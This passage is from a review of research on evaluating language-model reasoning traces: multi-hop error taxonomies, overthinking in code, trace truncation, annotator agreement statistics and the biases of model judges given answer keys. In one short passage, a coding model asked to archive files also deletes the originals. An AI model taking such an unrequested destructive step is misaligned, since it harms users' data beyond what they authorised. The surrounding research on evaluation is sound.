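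### Three versions of a scheme for multi-hop questions

In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) studied how thinking models fail when they have to connect facts from different documents. They first labelled reasoning traces as effective, underthinking, overthinking or faulty. Annotators struggled to tell underthinking from concise reasoning, and overthinking from reasoning that was long and wrong. "Faulty" covered everything from a false fact to a contradiction, so it gave little information about the error. The labels also overlapped, since a trace could be both faulty and too long.

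The second version had ten categories. Most depended on whether the model's hops were correct and how their number compared with the number the question required. Some also depended on the final answer. Annotators could count hops, but the categories still overlapped. An invented fact near the start of a trace could count as an irrelevant early hop, as part of a chain that was too short and partly wrong, or as a sign that the model had misread the question. Annotators also had trouble telling a shortcut from flawed logic.

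In the third version, a hop is a move to a document the model has not yet used, so going back to a page does not raise the count. Yadav and colleagues gave the final answer its own label, which let them merge two pairs of categories that had differed only in the answer. They also dropped a category for answers without any hops, which left seven categories. Agreement between annotators rose with each version.

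One of the questions, "Why did the founder of Versus die?", requires two hops. A page on the fashion line Versus names Gianni Versace as the founder, and a page on Versace reports that he was shot. The table shows how invented traces for this question would fit the seven categories.

| Category | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Right number of hops, all correct | Finds the founder on the first page and the cause of death on the second |
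| Right number of hops, some incorrect | Picks the wrong founder and looks up how that person died |
| Too few hops, all correct | Finds the founder and stops |
| Too few hops, some incorrect | Picks the wrong founder and stops |
| Too many hops, trailing irrelevance | Finds both facts, then reads about another designer |
| Too many hops, early irrelevance | Reads about another designer before finding the founder |
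| Question misinterpretation | Looks for the reason the fashion line closed |

In addition to the category, annotators mark coverage and overthinking. Coverage is whether the model used all the necessary documents. Overthinking is marked if the model brings in needless details from those documents or checks the same fact more than twice.

Suppose a model reads both pages, checks three times that Versace founded Versus, and answers that he was shot. Its labels are correct hops, complete coverage, a right answer and overthinking. If it had answered "a heart attack" after the same reasoning, only the answer label would change. Another model might read only the page on Versus and give the cause of Versace's death from memory. Its answer would also be right, but it would have too few hops and incomplete coverage.

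The scheme puts a trace in one of the "too many hops" categories if the model reads an unnecessary document, and marks it as overthinking if the model dwells on a necessary one. The published overthinking rates count only the overthinking mark, so they leave out some of what other studies would call overthinking.

### What the annotators found

Yadav and colleagues sampled 240 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. MuSiQue is the hardest of the three and supplies 20 documents per question. They gave the questions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and collected 1,440 outputs. They report analysing 1,080 of these after removing questions whose documents did not contain the answer.

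| Share of outputs marked as overthinking | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.1% | 22.7% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.9% | 18.7% | 53.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 19.1% | 12.0% | 41.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 30.9% | 28.0% | 50.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41.2% | 29.3% | 48.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 26.5% | 41.3% | 61.7% |

The MuSiQue percentages fit 60 questions per model, which gives a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The difference between DeepSeek-R1 and the 14-billion-parameter model is therefore meaningless, but every model overthought most on MuSiQue. (The other columns fit 68 and 75 questions. Together, these would make 1,218 outputs, and the paper does not explain the difference from 1,080.)

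Making too many hops was the most persistent error across models and datasets. It was most common on HotpotQA, where the overthinking label was much rarer than on MuSiQue. Distracting documents seem to lead models to do extra reading, which is a different problem from repeatedly going over the same fact.

Traces with early irrelevance ended in wrong answers more often than those with trailing irrelevance. Yadav and colleagues infer that irrelevant steps do more harm near the start, which may be true, but the definitions would produce much the same result anyway. A trace counts as trailing irrelevance only if the model has already completed all the required steps, whereas some of those steps may be missing or wrong in a trace with early irrelevance. A fairer comparison would include only traces in which the model completed every required step, and test whether the position of the irrelevant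 steps affected the answer.

Early irrelevance also became more common on questions with more hops. On four-hop questions, it accounted for 73% of outputs from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 45% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1 mini label each response by listing its hops and then choosing a category. This was about 20 times as fast as manual annotation. Its labels matched the human ones on 73.5% to 92.6% of outputs for 2WikiMultiHopQA, 65.3% to 76.0% for HotpotQA and 46.6% to 78.3% for MuSiQue, depending on which model had written the response. These figures are not corrected for chance, and most models' hops on 2WikiMultiHopQA were fully correct about 80% of the time, so a judge could score well there by giving every output that label. Agreement was lowest on MuSiQue for the two smallest models, where diagnosing the reasoning was most necessary.

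### Whether overthinking causes the wrong answers

Yadav and colleagues call overthinking "a systematic driver of reasoning collapse" because it accompanied many of the wrong answers on MuSiQue. They also report that answers marked as overthinking were almost always wrong on the two easier datasets.

That second observation conflicts with another of their results. They describe final answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA as nearly perfect, but the models overthought on 19% to 41% of its questions. If nearly all of those answers had been wrong, even the best model could not have scored much above 81%. The researchers may have meant the reverse, that most of the few wrong answers came with overthinking. That would fit the high accuracy, but it would also mean that the models usually answered correctly on this dataset even when they overthought.

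The pattern on MuSiQue could also arise because hard questions lead to both overthinking and wrong answers, even if overthinking itself causes no errors. Suppose a model overthinks on 10 of 100 easy questions and 60 of 100 hard ones. It gets 10% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones wrong, whether or not it overthinks. Of the 70 answers with overthinking, 31 are wrong (44%). Of the other 130, 29 are wrong (22%). Overthinking appears to double the error rate, although it has no effect in this example. Yadav and colleagues conclude that difficulty is the main cause of overthinking, which makes this explanation plausible.

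Comparing long and short answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, did this with three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems. They sampled many responses to each problem and measured how far each response's length was from the average for correct responses. Length made little difference to accuracy on problems that a model almost always or almost never solved. On problems it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, accuracy peaked near or slightly below this average and fell for much shorter or longer responses.

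The link between long reasoning and errors therefore doesn't come entirely from difficulty. But a response may be long because the model made an early mistake and then struggled with it, in which case the error caused the length. The same researchers also trained the smallest model to write less, and its accuracy improved on a notable share of the problems it had previously solved between a quarter and half of the time. This is better evidence that length causes errors, though some of the improvement may be chance, since problems chosen for low scores tend to score higher on a second measurement.

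More reasoning has mixed effects on factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that a higher reasoning setting led to fewer false answers from Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, but more from GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) reports that, with thinking on, Qwen3 models correctly answered some trivia questions they had missed with it off, but missed others they had got right. The paper suggests that when a model is unsure of a fact, more thinking supplies no new evidence and can lead it to mix up similar names.

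None of these studies used Yadav and colleagues' questions. Prefix probing, the method used in *Thinking Past the Answer*, could test the claim on those questions by showing whether a model had the right answer before it began to overthink.

### Right answers without every hop

Yadav and colleagues also state that right answers come "almost exclusively" from traces that have the right number of hops and in which every hop is correct. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, this is nearly inevitable because most traces fit that description, whether or not the hops are needed.

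The results on MuSiQue are harder to reconcile with the claim. The larger models' hops were fully correct in 45% to 65% of traces, while their answers were right relatively often. The gap was widest for DeepSeek-R1, which had very high accuracy but much lower reasoning fidelity (the share of traces with fully correct hops). If a model answers 80% of questions correctly but has fully correct hops in only 50% of traces, at least 30% of its traces must reach the right answer while departing from the required path, which contradicts the claim.

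Such departures are not always errors in the argument. A model that makes all the required hops and then reads an irrelevant page has complete support for its answer, but its trace doesn't count as fully correct. This pattern, called trailing irrelevance, appeared in 37% of DeepSeek-R1's traces on questions that required an unstated link between facts. DeepSeek-R1's low fidelity may therefore partly reflect unnecessary reading. Other right answers came from shortcuts, as when Claude 3.7 Sonnet skipped hops on questions that compared two people or things.

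Even when a trace contains every hop, the model may not have needed them all. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, removed the evidence for one hop, and asked again. The behavioral necessity rate is the share of these removals that stop the model from giving the right answer, averaged over questions. For example, if a model still explains Versace's death without the page on Versus but fails without the page on Versace, the rate for that question is 50%.

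The average rate was 27.4% on MuSiQue, 17.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 16.6% on HotpotQA. Removing a similar amount of background text from the MuSiQue questions left accuracy almost unchanged (87.3%, compared with 87.4% for the full text). The models could usually answer without the evidence for any one hop, perhaps because they remembered the missing fact, found it in another document or picked up a cue from the wording.

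Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with invented names and added false trails that led to other answers. The necessity rate rose to 94.4%, and accuracy ranged from 68.5% to 83.5%, so the models could follow the required steps on most questions when they had to. On the original questions, however, neither a right answer nor a complete list of hops shows that the model needed the documents.

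### Efficiency, logic and completeness in code

A programming task has no list of required hops, and two good solutions may use different approaches. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) therefore had people judge the reasoning against the task description. They tested six models: DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash and QwQ. The models were given 100 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a test of practical programming with common software libraries, and 14 of the tasks were from its "hard" set.

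The researchers told every model to set out its reasoning in numbered steps, and the resulting explanations averaged 6.3 steps. They did this even for DeepSeek-R1, which supplies its raw trace separately, because raw traces were long, hard to interpret and not available in the same form for every model. In writing an explanation on request, a model may have left out false starts and repeated checks that its raw trace would contain. The study's figures for overthinking therefore describe how models present their reasoning, and could be far too low for the raw traces.

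The evaluators were 21 graduate students in computing, and three of them labelled each task. They gave each explanation three scores:

- efficiency = essential steps / all steps
- logic consistency = coherent transitions between steps / all transitions
- completeness = requirements addressed / all requirements

The researchers then sorted the faults into types. The shares below are of all 600 explanations, and one explanation can have several faults.

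| Group | Share | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 44.5% | Reasoning cut off; missed requirement; missed edge case |
| Efficiency | 33.5% | Redundancy; overthinking |
| Logic | 7.5% | Inconsistency; misread requirement |

Missed edge cases were the most common type, at 32.17%. An edge case is an unusual input or situation that a program should handle, such as an empty file or a missing column. In just over half of these explanations, the model failed to plan checks on input values.

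Redundancy appeared in 23.33% of explanations and has two subtypes. In a redundant walkthrough, the model describes its plan again. In one explanation, the eleventh step repeated the order of error handling given earlier. In a restatement, the model repeats information from the task, such as the list of required imports.

Overthinking also has two subtypes. In self-debate, the model keeps returning to the same options without deciding. For example, one model that was asked to count the brackets in a table went back and forth over how to write the search pattern. In the other subtype, the model goes beyond the requirements. One model that was asked to plot random walks added axis labels and a title, which were not required.

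The boundary of the last subtype is unclear. In the same plotting task, the model also made the walks two-dimensional when one dimension was enough, which changes the result and is more serious than an extra title. In another task, a model was asked to archive files and decided to delete the originals afterwards. This also went beyond the requirements, but the researchers classified it as a misread requirement, which is a logic fault.

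Edge cases raise a similar problem. One explanation lost credit because the model had not planned for missing columns or non-numeric scores, although the task mentioned neither. The definition of going beyond the requirements includes "assuming unstated requirements", so a cautious check could count as overthinking if a model includes it and as a completeness fault if the model leaves it out. The three evaluators agreed closely on the scores, but that doesn't show which extra checks a good programmer would make.

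Completeness faults were common, but the correlation between less complete reasoning and failed programs was weak, at 0.219 on hard tasks and 0.096 on ordinary ones. DeepSeek-R1's explanations addressed 98.9% of requirements on average, but its programs passed the tests on only 37% of the ordinary tasks and 14% of the hard ones. A model can mention every requirement and still write a bug, and the tests may not cover an edge case that its explanation omitted.

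### Making the reasoning longer or shorter

Xue and colleagues also tested whether the number of steps affects success. They asked each model to retry the tasks it had failed, using 10% to 100% more steps. In one case, going from six steps to nine fixed the program because the model now handled an empty file and a missing one. But accuracy did not rise steadily with the number of steps, and each model had small peaks at different points, such as 50% to 60% more steps for the two Gemini models and about 80% more for DeepSeek-R1.

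Those peaks may be due to chance, because each task got several new attempts and the researchers did not compare them with reruns at the original length. Each model had also failed only 9 to 12 of the hard tasks, so solving one more raised the rate by at least eight points.

For tasks that a model had solved, the researchers cut the number of steps to find how many they could remove before the program failed. On ordinary tasks, programs often still worked after a cut of 10% to 30%. On hard tasks, most models failed after a cut of 10%. With four steps instead of seven, one model no longer planned to read the input file or save its output, and it failed.

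The result for hard tasks is much weaker than it seems, because each model had solved only two to five of them. Cutting a six-step explanation by 10% also removes less than one step, so some failures may have happened only because the model does not solve the task every time. The example of the missing file operations is more convincing, because the omitted steps match what was missing from the program.

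### Raw traces in code generation and bug fixing

*Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies the raw traces of four open-weight models on 866 Python tasks from three benchmarks. In HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, the models have to write a function and a harder one that uses it. BugsInPy contains real bugs from open-source projects.

One trace shows how much a numbered explanation can leave out. When asked for a function that returns the two closest numbers in a list, Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning, including 2,923 tokens revising code, and then a correct 12-line solution. The complete function appeared 211 tokens before the end of the trace, so most of the length came from working towards a finished solution rather than checking it afterwards.

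The researchers divided 104 traces into 3,943 segments at blank lines, and split the longest segments further. Annotators labelled the main activity in each segment using six categories, including closure, in which the model writes that its answer is ready.

| Activity | Code generation | Bug fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an implementation or repair | 43.0% | 37.1% |
| Checking a proposed solution | 34.3% | 4.8% |
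| Understanding the task | 17.1% | Not among the largest |
| Finding the cause or location of a fault | 0% | 46.1% |

These labels do not show whether a segment is correct or necessary. A check that finds a bug gets the same label as one that repeats an earlier check. The sample also excludes traces longer than 3,000 tokens, which probably contain the most repetition. The study is therefore useful alongside an error taxonomy but cannot replace one.

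Huang and colleagues tested whether the reasoning was useful by running Qwen3-32B five times with thinking on and five times with it off. Thinking raised average accuracy from 71.1% to 76.5% on HumanEval Pro and from 3.5% to 7.9% on BugsInPy. On MBPP Pro, accuracy rose from 68.1% to 69.5%, which was not statistically significant, even though the median trace had more than 2,000 tokens.

They then cut stored traces short and had Qwen3-32B, with thinking off, write a new solution from what remained. For a fair comparison, the same model also wrote solutions from the full traces. The table averages the published results over the four models that produced the traces and the two code generation tests.

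| Part of the trace kept | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| First 25% | −2.9 |
| First 50% | −1.4 |
| First 75% | −0.4 |

The researchers' conclusion that about half of each trace is removable is too strong. None of the individual drops in accuracy was statistically significant, but accuracy fell in seven of the eight comparisons that kept half the trace, and the average loss grew as they removed more. They also corrected for 180 separate tests, which makes a small real loss hard to detect.

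The loss was small partly because reasoning added only a few points to begin with. On HumanEval Pro, Qwen3-32B scored 71.1% without reasoning, 74.2% with the first half of its own traces and 76.8% with the full traces. Half the reasoning therefore preserved only about half of the benefit. This is a rough estimate because the 71.1% comes from separate runs, but it suggests that the second half of the traces also improved accuracy.

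Two rules based on a trace's content did no better overall than cutting the trace in half. A rule that stopped at repeated wording removed only 2% to 6% of the reasoning in code generation. Stopping soon after the first complete piece of code helped some models and harmed others, perhaps because a first draft often needs revision. No version fixed more than 8.7% of the bugs in the bug-fixing task, which is too few to support a conclusion.

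### Too much and too little in the two domains

Annotators can use the required path to judge how much reasoning a document question needs, but for code they have only the task description and their own view of good practice.

| | Document questions (Yadav and colleagues) | Code (Xue and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Too little | A required hop or document is missing | A requirement or edge case is missing, or the reasoning breaks off |
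| Too much | The model reads an unnecessary document, adds needless details or checks a fact more than twice | The model repeats information, debates the same options or adds something the task did not ask for |

A limit on checks makes more sense for the document questions than for code, because reading the page on Versus a third time will give the same founder. A program can fail in many ways, and each check may test a different input. More than a third of the segments in Huang and colleagues' code generation traces were checks, so applying a limit from question answering to code could label much ordinary testing as overthinking. The hop count can also be too strict for document questions. If two founders have similar names, it is sensible to read one more page to tell them apart, even though this exceeds the required number of hops.

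Reasoning that breaks off is especially hard to classify. Xue and colleagues treat it as incomplete, but a model may break off because it has used its whole token limit on reasoning. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) call this overflow in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*. They tested seven open-weight models with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. For several combinations of model and test, more than half of the responses overflowed, mostly on harder problems.

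A program found long repeated passages in 94% of the overflowed traces, but in only 1% of traces that ran past 16,000 tokens and still reached an answer. Length alone is therefore a poor sign of wasted reasoning, and a model stuck in a loop needs a different fix from one still working through a hard problem. When Twist and colleagues forced models to start answering after a set amount of reasoning, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model rose by almost 20 points. But they chose the best limit after seeing the results, and no single limit suited every model. Reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 25 and 30 points on two sets of competition problems, so stopping it too early could lower accuracy.

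When the task is to write code, researchers can settle some disputes about unnecessary reasoning steps by running the program. If a model considers an empty file and its program then handles one correctly, that step had a purpose even if the task never mentioned empty files. Xue and colleagues used the benchmark's own tests, which may not include an empty file. Adding tests for the edge cases that evaluators listed would show which omissions from the reasoning led to faulty programs and which the model had handled in the code without mentioning them.

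## How reliable the labels of human annotators and model judges are

Most labels in this field depend on the judgement of a person or a model, although running a program can show whether a reasoning step mattered to the code. Researchers test such labels by having two or more annotators label the same items independently and measuring how often they agree. Low agreement shows that many of the labels are unreliable, but annotators who agree may still share a mistake.

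### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement, the share of items that two annotators label the same way, can be high even if neither reads the items. For example, two annotators who each mark a random 95% of steps as correct will agree on about 90% of all steps.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the raw agreement, and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction using observed and expected disagreement:

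alpha = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

Alpha works for any number of annotators, even if some skipped items. The table shows both measures for two invented cases. In both, two annotators label 100 steps, and each marks five errors that the other does not.

| | Errors are common | Errors are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators mark an error | 45 | 1 |
| Both mark the step as correct | 45 | 89 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
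| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 88.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.12 |

When errors are rare, two annotators might each mark 94 of 100 steps as correct. They would then agree on 88.7% of the steps by chance, so actual agreement of 90% is barely better and gives a kappa of only 0.11. Between them they would flag 11 steps as errors but agree on only one, so their labels are a poor guide to where the errors are. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a statistics paper, finds that kappa tends to be low despite high agreement once more than about 60% of items share a label. Error labels on reasoning steps will often pass that point, because most steps are correct.

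Kappa can also be low because one category has very few cases. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two annotators read 60 traces in which a model had adopted another model's wrong answer and judged whether each trace engaged with the evidence. They agreed on 59 of the 60, yet kappa was only 0.66. These figures imply that there was only one trace that both annotators classed as not engaging with the evidence. If both had classed it as engaging, kappa would have been zero, with the same raw agreement.

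A kappa near zero can reflect real disagreement, but it can also occur when annotators usually agree. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026), a study of reasoning about audio, reports near-zero kappas for several questions even though annotators agreed on them 88% to 97% of the time. Kappa was also near zero (−0.09) when annotators chose the better reasoned of two traces, but they agreed on that choice only half the time.

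Gong and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one label dominates. It was 0.98 for their traces. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values cannot be compared, and that the usual descriptions of kappa values do not apply to AC1. AC1 can also hide the most important problem here, since it would be 0.89 in the invented case with rare errors, even though the annotators agreed on only one error.

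A more direct check is to calculate agreement on the rare label alone. In the invented case, the annotators used the label "error" 12 times in total, and two of those labels matched, so agreement was 17%. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a study of questions that require several facts, reports this kind of agreement for its yes-or-no labels, with values from 75.4% to 99.2%.

### Labelling 237 physics solutions

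*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (September 2026) measured separately how well annotators agree on whether an answer is right, whether the reasoning contains an error, and where the first error is. The researchers selected physics questions with exact answers and several required steps from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. They reviewed 99 of these closely and judged the official answer to be incorrect or physically defective in 16.

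They used nine questions for a pilot and dropped another 11, mostly because the questions were ill-posed or had more than one defensible answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered the remaining 79, producing 237 solutions. The prompt required numbered steps, each with one logical operation, so these were written-up solutions and not the models' raw traces.

In the pilot, six annotators labelled 18 solutions. The table shows the raw agreement between pairs of annotators.

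| What the annotators had to decide | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the final answer was correct | 0.930 |
| Whether the solution contained an error | 0.859 |
| The first false step, within one step | 0.643 |
| The first false step, exactly | 0.434 |

The annotators also labelled the type of error and rated how coherent each solution was, but the researchers dropped both labels. 92.2% of the coherence ratings were the same, so they gave almost no information about how the solutions differed. 74.5% of the error-type labels fell into two categories.

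Finding the first false step is hard partly because readers tend to look for the mistake that made the answer wrong. In an example from the instructions, step 2 uses a height of 2*R* where the problem gives *R*, and step 7 makes a separate mistake that determines the answer. The correct label is step 2, but an annotator who works backwards from the answer will probably choose step 7.

For the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two models labelled all of them through a debate. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled each solution, GPT-5.5 argued against its label, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also labelled each solution independently, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing everything. The lead author combined the labels from the physicists and the models, and resolved disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

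The physicists and the models agreed on whether the answer was correct in 95.6% of cases and on whether there was an error in 79.3%. When both named a first false step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for steps picked at random. Corrected for chance with the kappa formula, this agreement is about 0.43. That is much better than guessing, but a study that used only the physicists' labels would often place the first error at a different step than one that used only the models' labels.

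### Right answers with an error in the reasoning

In the final labels, 130 solutions had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer with an error in the reasoning. The researchers sorted these 24 by the role the error played.

| Role of the error | Solutions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Made while exploring, or later repaired | 8 | The model claims that a quantity equals one, then calculates its true value several steps later. |
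| In a supplementary claim | 7 | The question asks for the amplitude of a wave, and the model also describes its phase incorrectly. |
| In a calculation, without affecting the answer | 7 | A wrong factor appears twice and cancels. |
| In the central argument | 2 | The model gives an invalid reason for a correct conclusion. |

One of the two central failures was on a question about how fitting a mute to a violin's bridge changes a model of the instrument. The correct answer was that a certain resonance frequency goes down. The language model answered "down", but gave as its reason a fall in amplitude, which is a different quantity. In the other failure, it had to count the values below 14 in a series. It wrongly claimed that two values, about 11.79 and 11.85, were identical, but its count was still right because both are below 14.

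The number of right answers counted as having flawed reasoning depends heavily on the rule. If any false step counts, it is 24 of 154 (16%). If only a failure of the central argument counts, it is two (1.3%). The researchers present those two cases as illustrations, not as an estimate of how often such failures occur.

### Judges with and without the answer key

The researchers then asked eight model judges, from Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5, to find the first false step in each solution. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions a judge flags and the share of clean solutions it passes. Guessing scores 0.5, and a judge that flags almost everything can't score much higher. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, caught 97% of the flawed solutions but passed only 8% of the clean ones, for a score of 0.525.

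| What the judge saw | Balanced accuracy | Flawed solutions in which it found the exact first error |
|---|---|---|
| The solution only | 0.637 | 26.1% |
| The correct answer, described as unverified | 0.712 | 29.1% |
| The correct answer, described as correct | 0.796 | 37.9% |

These are averages, and the judges differed widely. Without the answer, Fable 5 scored 0.844 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.528.

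Nearly all the improvement in detecting errors came from solutions with wrong answers. The judges flagged 29.9 percentage points more of these solutions when they knew the correct answer. Qwen3-32B, which had barely done better than guessing when it didn't know the answer, now flagged 96% of them, almost as many as Fable 5 at 99%. On the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, the share flagged fell from about 52% to 44%, even though the prompt warned that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) includes a similar tendency in its list of known biases of model judges. It calls this "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores errors in the steps and looks only at the result.

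A judge could score high on this test without reading any of the reasoning. A rule that flags a solution only if its final answer differs from the answer key would catch the 83 of 107 flawed solutions that have wrong answers (77.6%) and miss the 24 that have right ones. It would also pass all 130 clean solutions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of 77.6% and 100%, would be 0.888, which is higher than the judges' average with the key and higher than Fable 5's score without it. The rule does well because most of the flawed solutions have wrong answers, but it cannot locate the errors in them.

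### False answer keys

To test how much the judges relied on the answer key, the researchers gave seven of them a false one and left the solutions unchanged. For 82 flawed solutions with wrong answers, the false key listed the solution's own answer as correct. With this key, the judges flagged 65.9 percentage points fewer of these solutions than with the true key, and 38.9 points fewer than with no key. Fable 5 flagged 83% of them without a key but only 19% with the false one.

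The false key also led judges to pass solutions containing errors that they had already found. In 177 cases, a judge had located the exact first error without a key. Judges passed 98 of these solutions when given the false key and two when given the true key.

The researchers also took 50 clean solutions and told the judges that a wrong answer from another model was correct. The share of these solutions that the judges flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 82.9% of the new flags, the judge claimed to have found an error in a step before the final answer. A judge can therefore give a specific but false explanation of what is wrong.

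When a judge uses an answer key, the resulting score combines checking the reasoning with comparing answers, and readers may take it as a measure of checking the reasoning alone. It is still reasonable for a judge to use a key that it has been told is correct, because a solution that disagrees with a correct key must contain a mistake somewhere.

### How far the physics results go

The main limit is that only 24 solutions had a right answer but flawed reasoning. The 95% interval for the key's effect on detection in these solutions runs from a fall of 19.6 percentage points to a rise of 3.0. There is no sign that the key helped, but the study doesn't establish that it made detection worse. The lead author also had to settle the label in 16 of the 24 cases.

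In 22 of these solutions, the error did not undermine the argument for the answer. Some judges may have noticed such errors and considered them too minor to report, although they were told to flag any false step. The most important case is a right answer with an invalid central argument, but there were only two examples of it, far too few to show how well judges detect it.

The human and model annotators also knew the correct answers, so they may have missed subtle errors in solutions that ended with the right answer. Some of the 130 "clean" solutions may therefore be flawed. GPT-5.5 also helped label solutions it had written. These problems matter less for the first false-key test, because it compares verdicts on the same text and uses only solutions with wrong answers, which the annotators could identify reliably.

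### What this means for judges in other studies

Several studies described earlier gave their judges the correct answer or a full solution. Wang and colleagues did this to judge whether an abandoned thought could have led to the right answer, and Woodward and colleagues did it to find errors in physics traces. Some of these tasks require the answer or solution. Having it can also help a judge that could not solve the problem alone, as suggested by the rise from 26.1% to 37.9% in the share of first errors located exactly.

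But the answer key can distort comparisons between right and wrong answers, because a judge that can see from the key that an answer is wrong may search harder for errors in the reasoning behind it. This can happen on every problem when judges have the key, whereas in *Reasoning Jury*, where they had no key, it could happen only on problems they could solve themselves.

The answer key may also affect where judges place an error. In the physics study, judges flagged a step after the true first error in 20.9% of flawed solutions without the key and 34.7% with it. They may have worked backwards from the answer, but the study did not test that explanation. If judges flag errors too late, a study of first errors will find too many late in the trace.

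The false-key results matter in practice because answer keys often contain mistakes; 16 of the 99 physics questions had defective answers. When the key is wrong, a judge may accept bad reasoning from a model that makes the same mistake, or report an error that isn't there when the model is right.

Judges sometimes fail in the opposite way, by ignoring the answer key. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the correct answers to factual questions with other answers and told judges to grade by the replacements. The judges often followed their own knowledge, especially on well-known facts. This may be consistent with the physics results, since a judge that can't solve a hard physics problem has little besides the key to grade by. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), by some of the same researchers as the physics study, found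 that judges given a false model solution marked correct student work as wrong. The false solution affected their ranking of the answers less. Gemini 3 Pro's rank correlation with human marks fell from 0.845 without a solution to 0.744 with the false one.

Even a judge that can look up evidence for itself can be swayed by a false note. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge inspected a database, confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows correctly, and scored the work 0.99. When the same work came with a false note from an "expert", the judge again confirmed all 200 rows but scored the work 0.70 and failed it.

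### Errors that depend on the step and the prompt

Model judges make more mistakes on some kinds of step than others, so their errors don't cancel out in a large sample as random errors partly would. *LUCID* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini under-rated calculation steps by 14.6 percentage points and checking steps by 11.9. The model under-rated restatements in the last fifth of a solution by 43.9 points, perhaps because it penalised them for repeating earlier steps.

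GPT-5-mini rated checks in the first fifth of a solution 13.7 points too high, but rated later checks too low. A thinking model tends to write checks and restatements after it has reached its answer. A judge with this bias would report too many errors in that part of the solution and make overthinking appear more harmful than it is.

The wording of the judge's instructions can matter even more. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used four versions of a prompt to label how models dealt with a wrong value in their reasoning. Agreement with human labels on 419 items ranged from 20.3% to 84.2%, and was 63.0% for the prompt used in the main study. The researchers think the main reason for the differences was a clause about models that use the correct value without pointing out the mistake. The sample deliberately included many items on which the four versions disagreed, so the range would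 be narrower in ordinary use.

Because of these problems, a single agreement figure is limited evidence of how reliable the labels are. The multi-hop judge used by Yadav and colleagues matched human labels much less often on the hardest dataset, and most of the sections that DeltaBench's best judge flagged were not faulty.

### Labels for what a step does

Labels for the function of a step, such as planning or checking, often seem more reliable than labels for its faults. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used two models to divide 3,376 coding traces into eight kinds of action, including understanding the problem, designing a solution and verifying it. When two people relabelled a random sample, their labels agreed with the models' with a kappa of 0.816.

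That kappa measures agreement between people and models, and agreement between two people might be higher or lower. Yin and colleagues used a different procedure to decide whether each trace was valid. Three model judges each voted three times, and people decided only the cases in which the combined confidence was 0.8 or lower. Repeated votes make the labels more stable, but the nine votes are not independent because they come from only three models. If the judges share a mistake and their combined confidence is above 0.8, no person reviews the case.

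Lee and colleagues also found high agreement among the ReasoningFlow annotators on the function of each step, although a colleague had already divided the traces into steps.

Descriptive labels can be unreliable too. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) asked models whether one statement follows from another. Two annotators then labelled the style of the reasoning as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.29 on a thinking model's reasoning and 0.15 on a non-thinking model's. They mostly disagreed about whether reasoning was formal or mixed.

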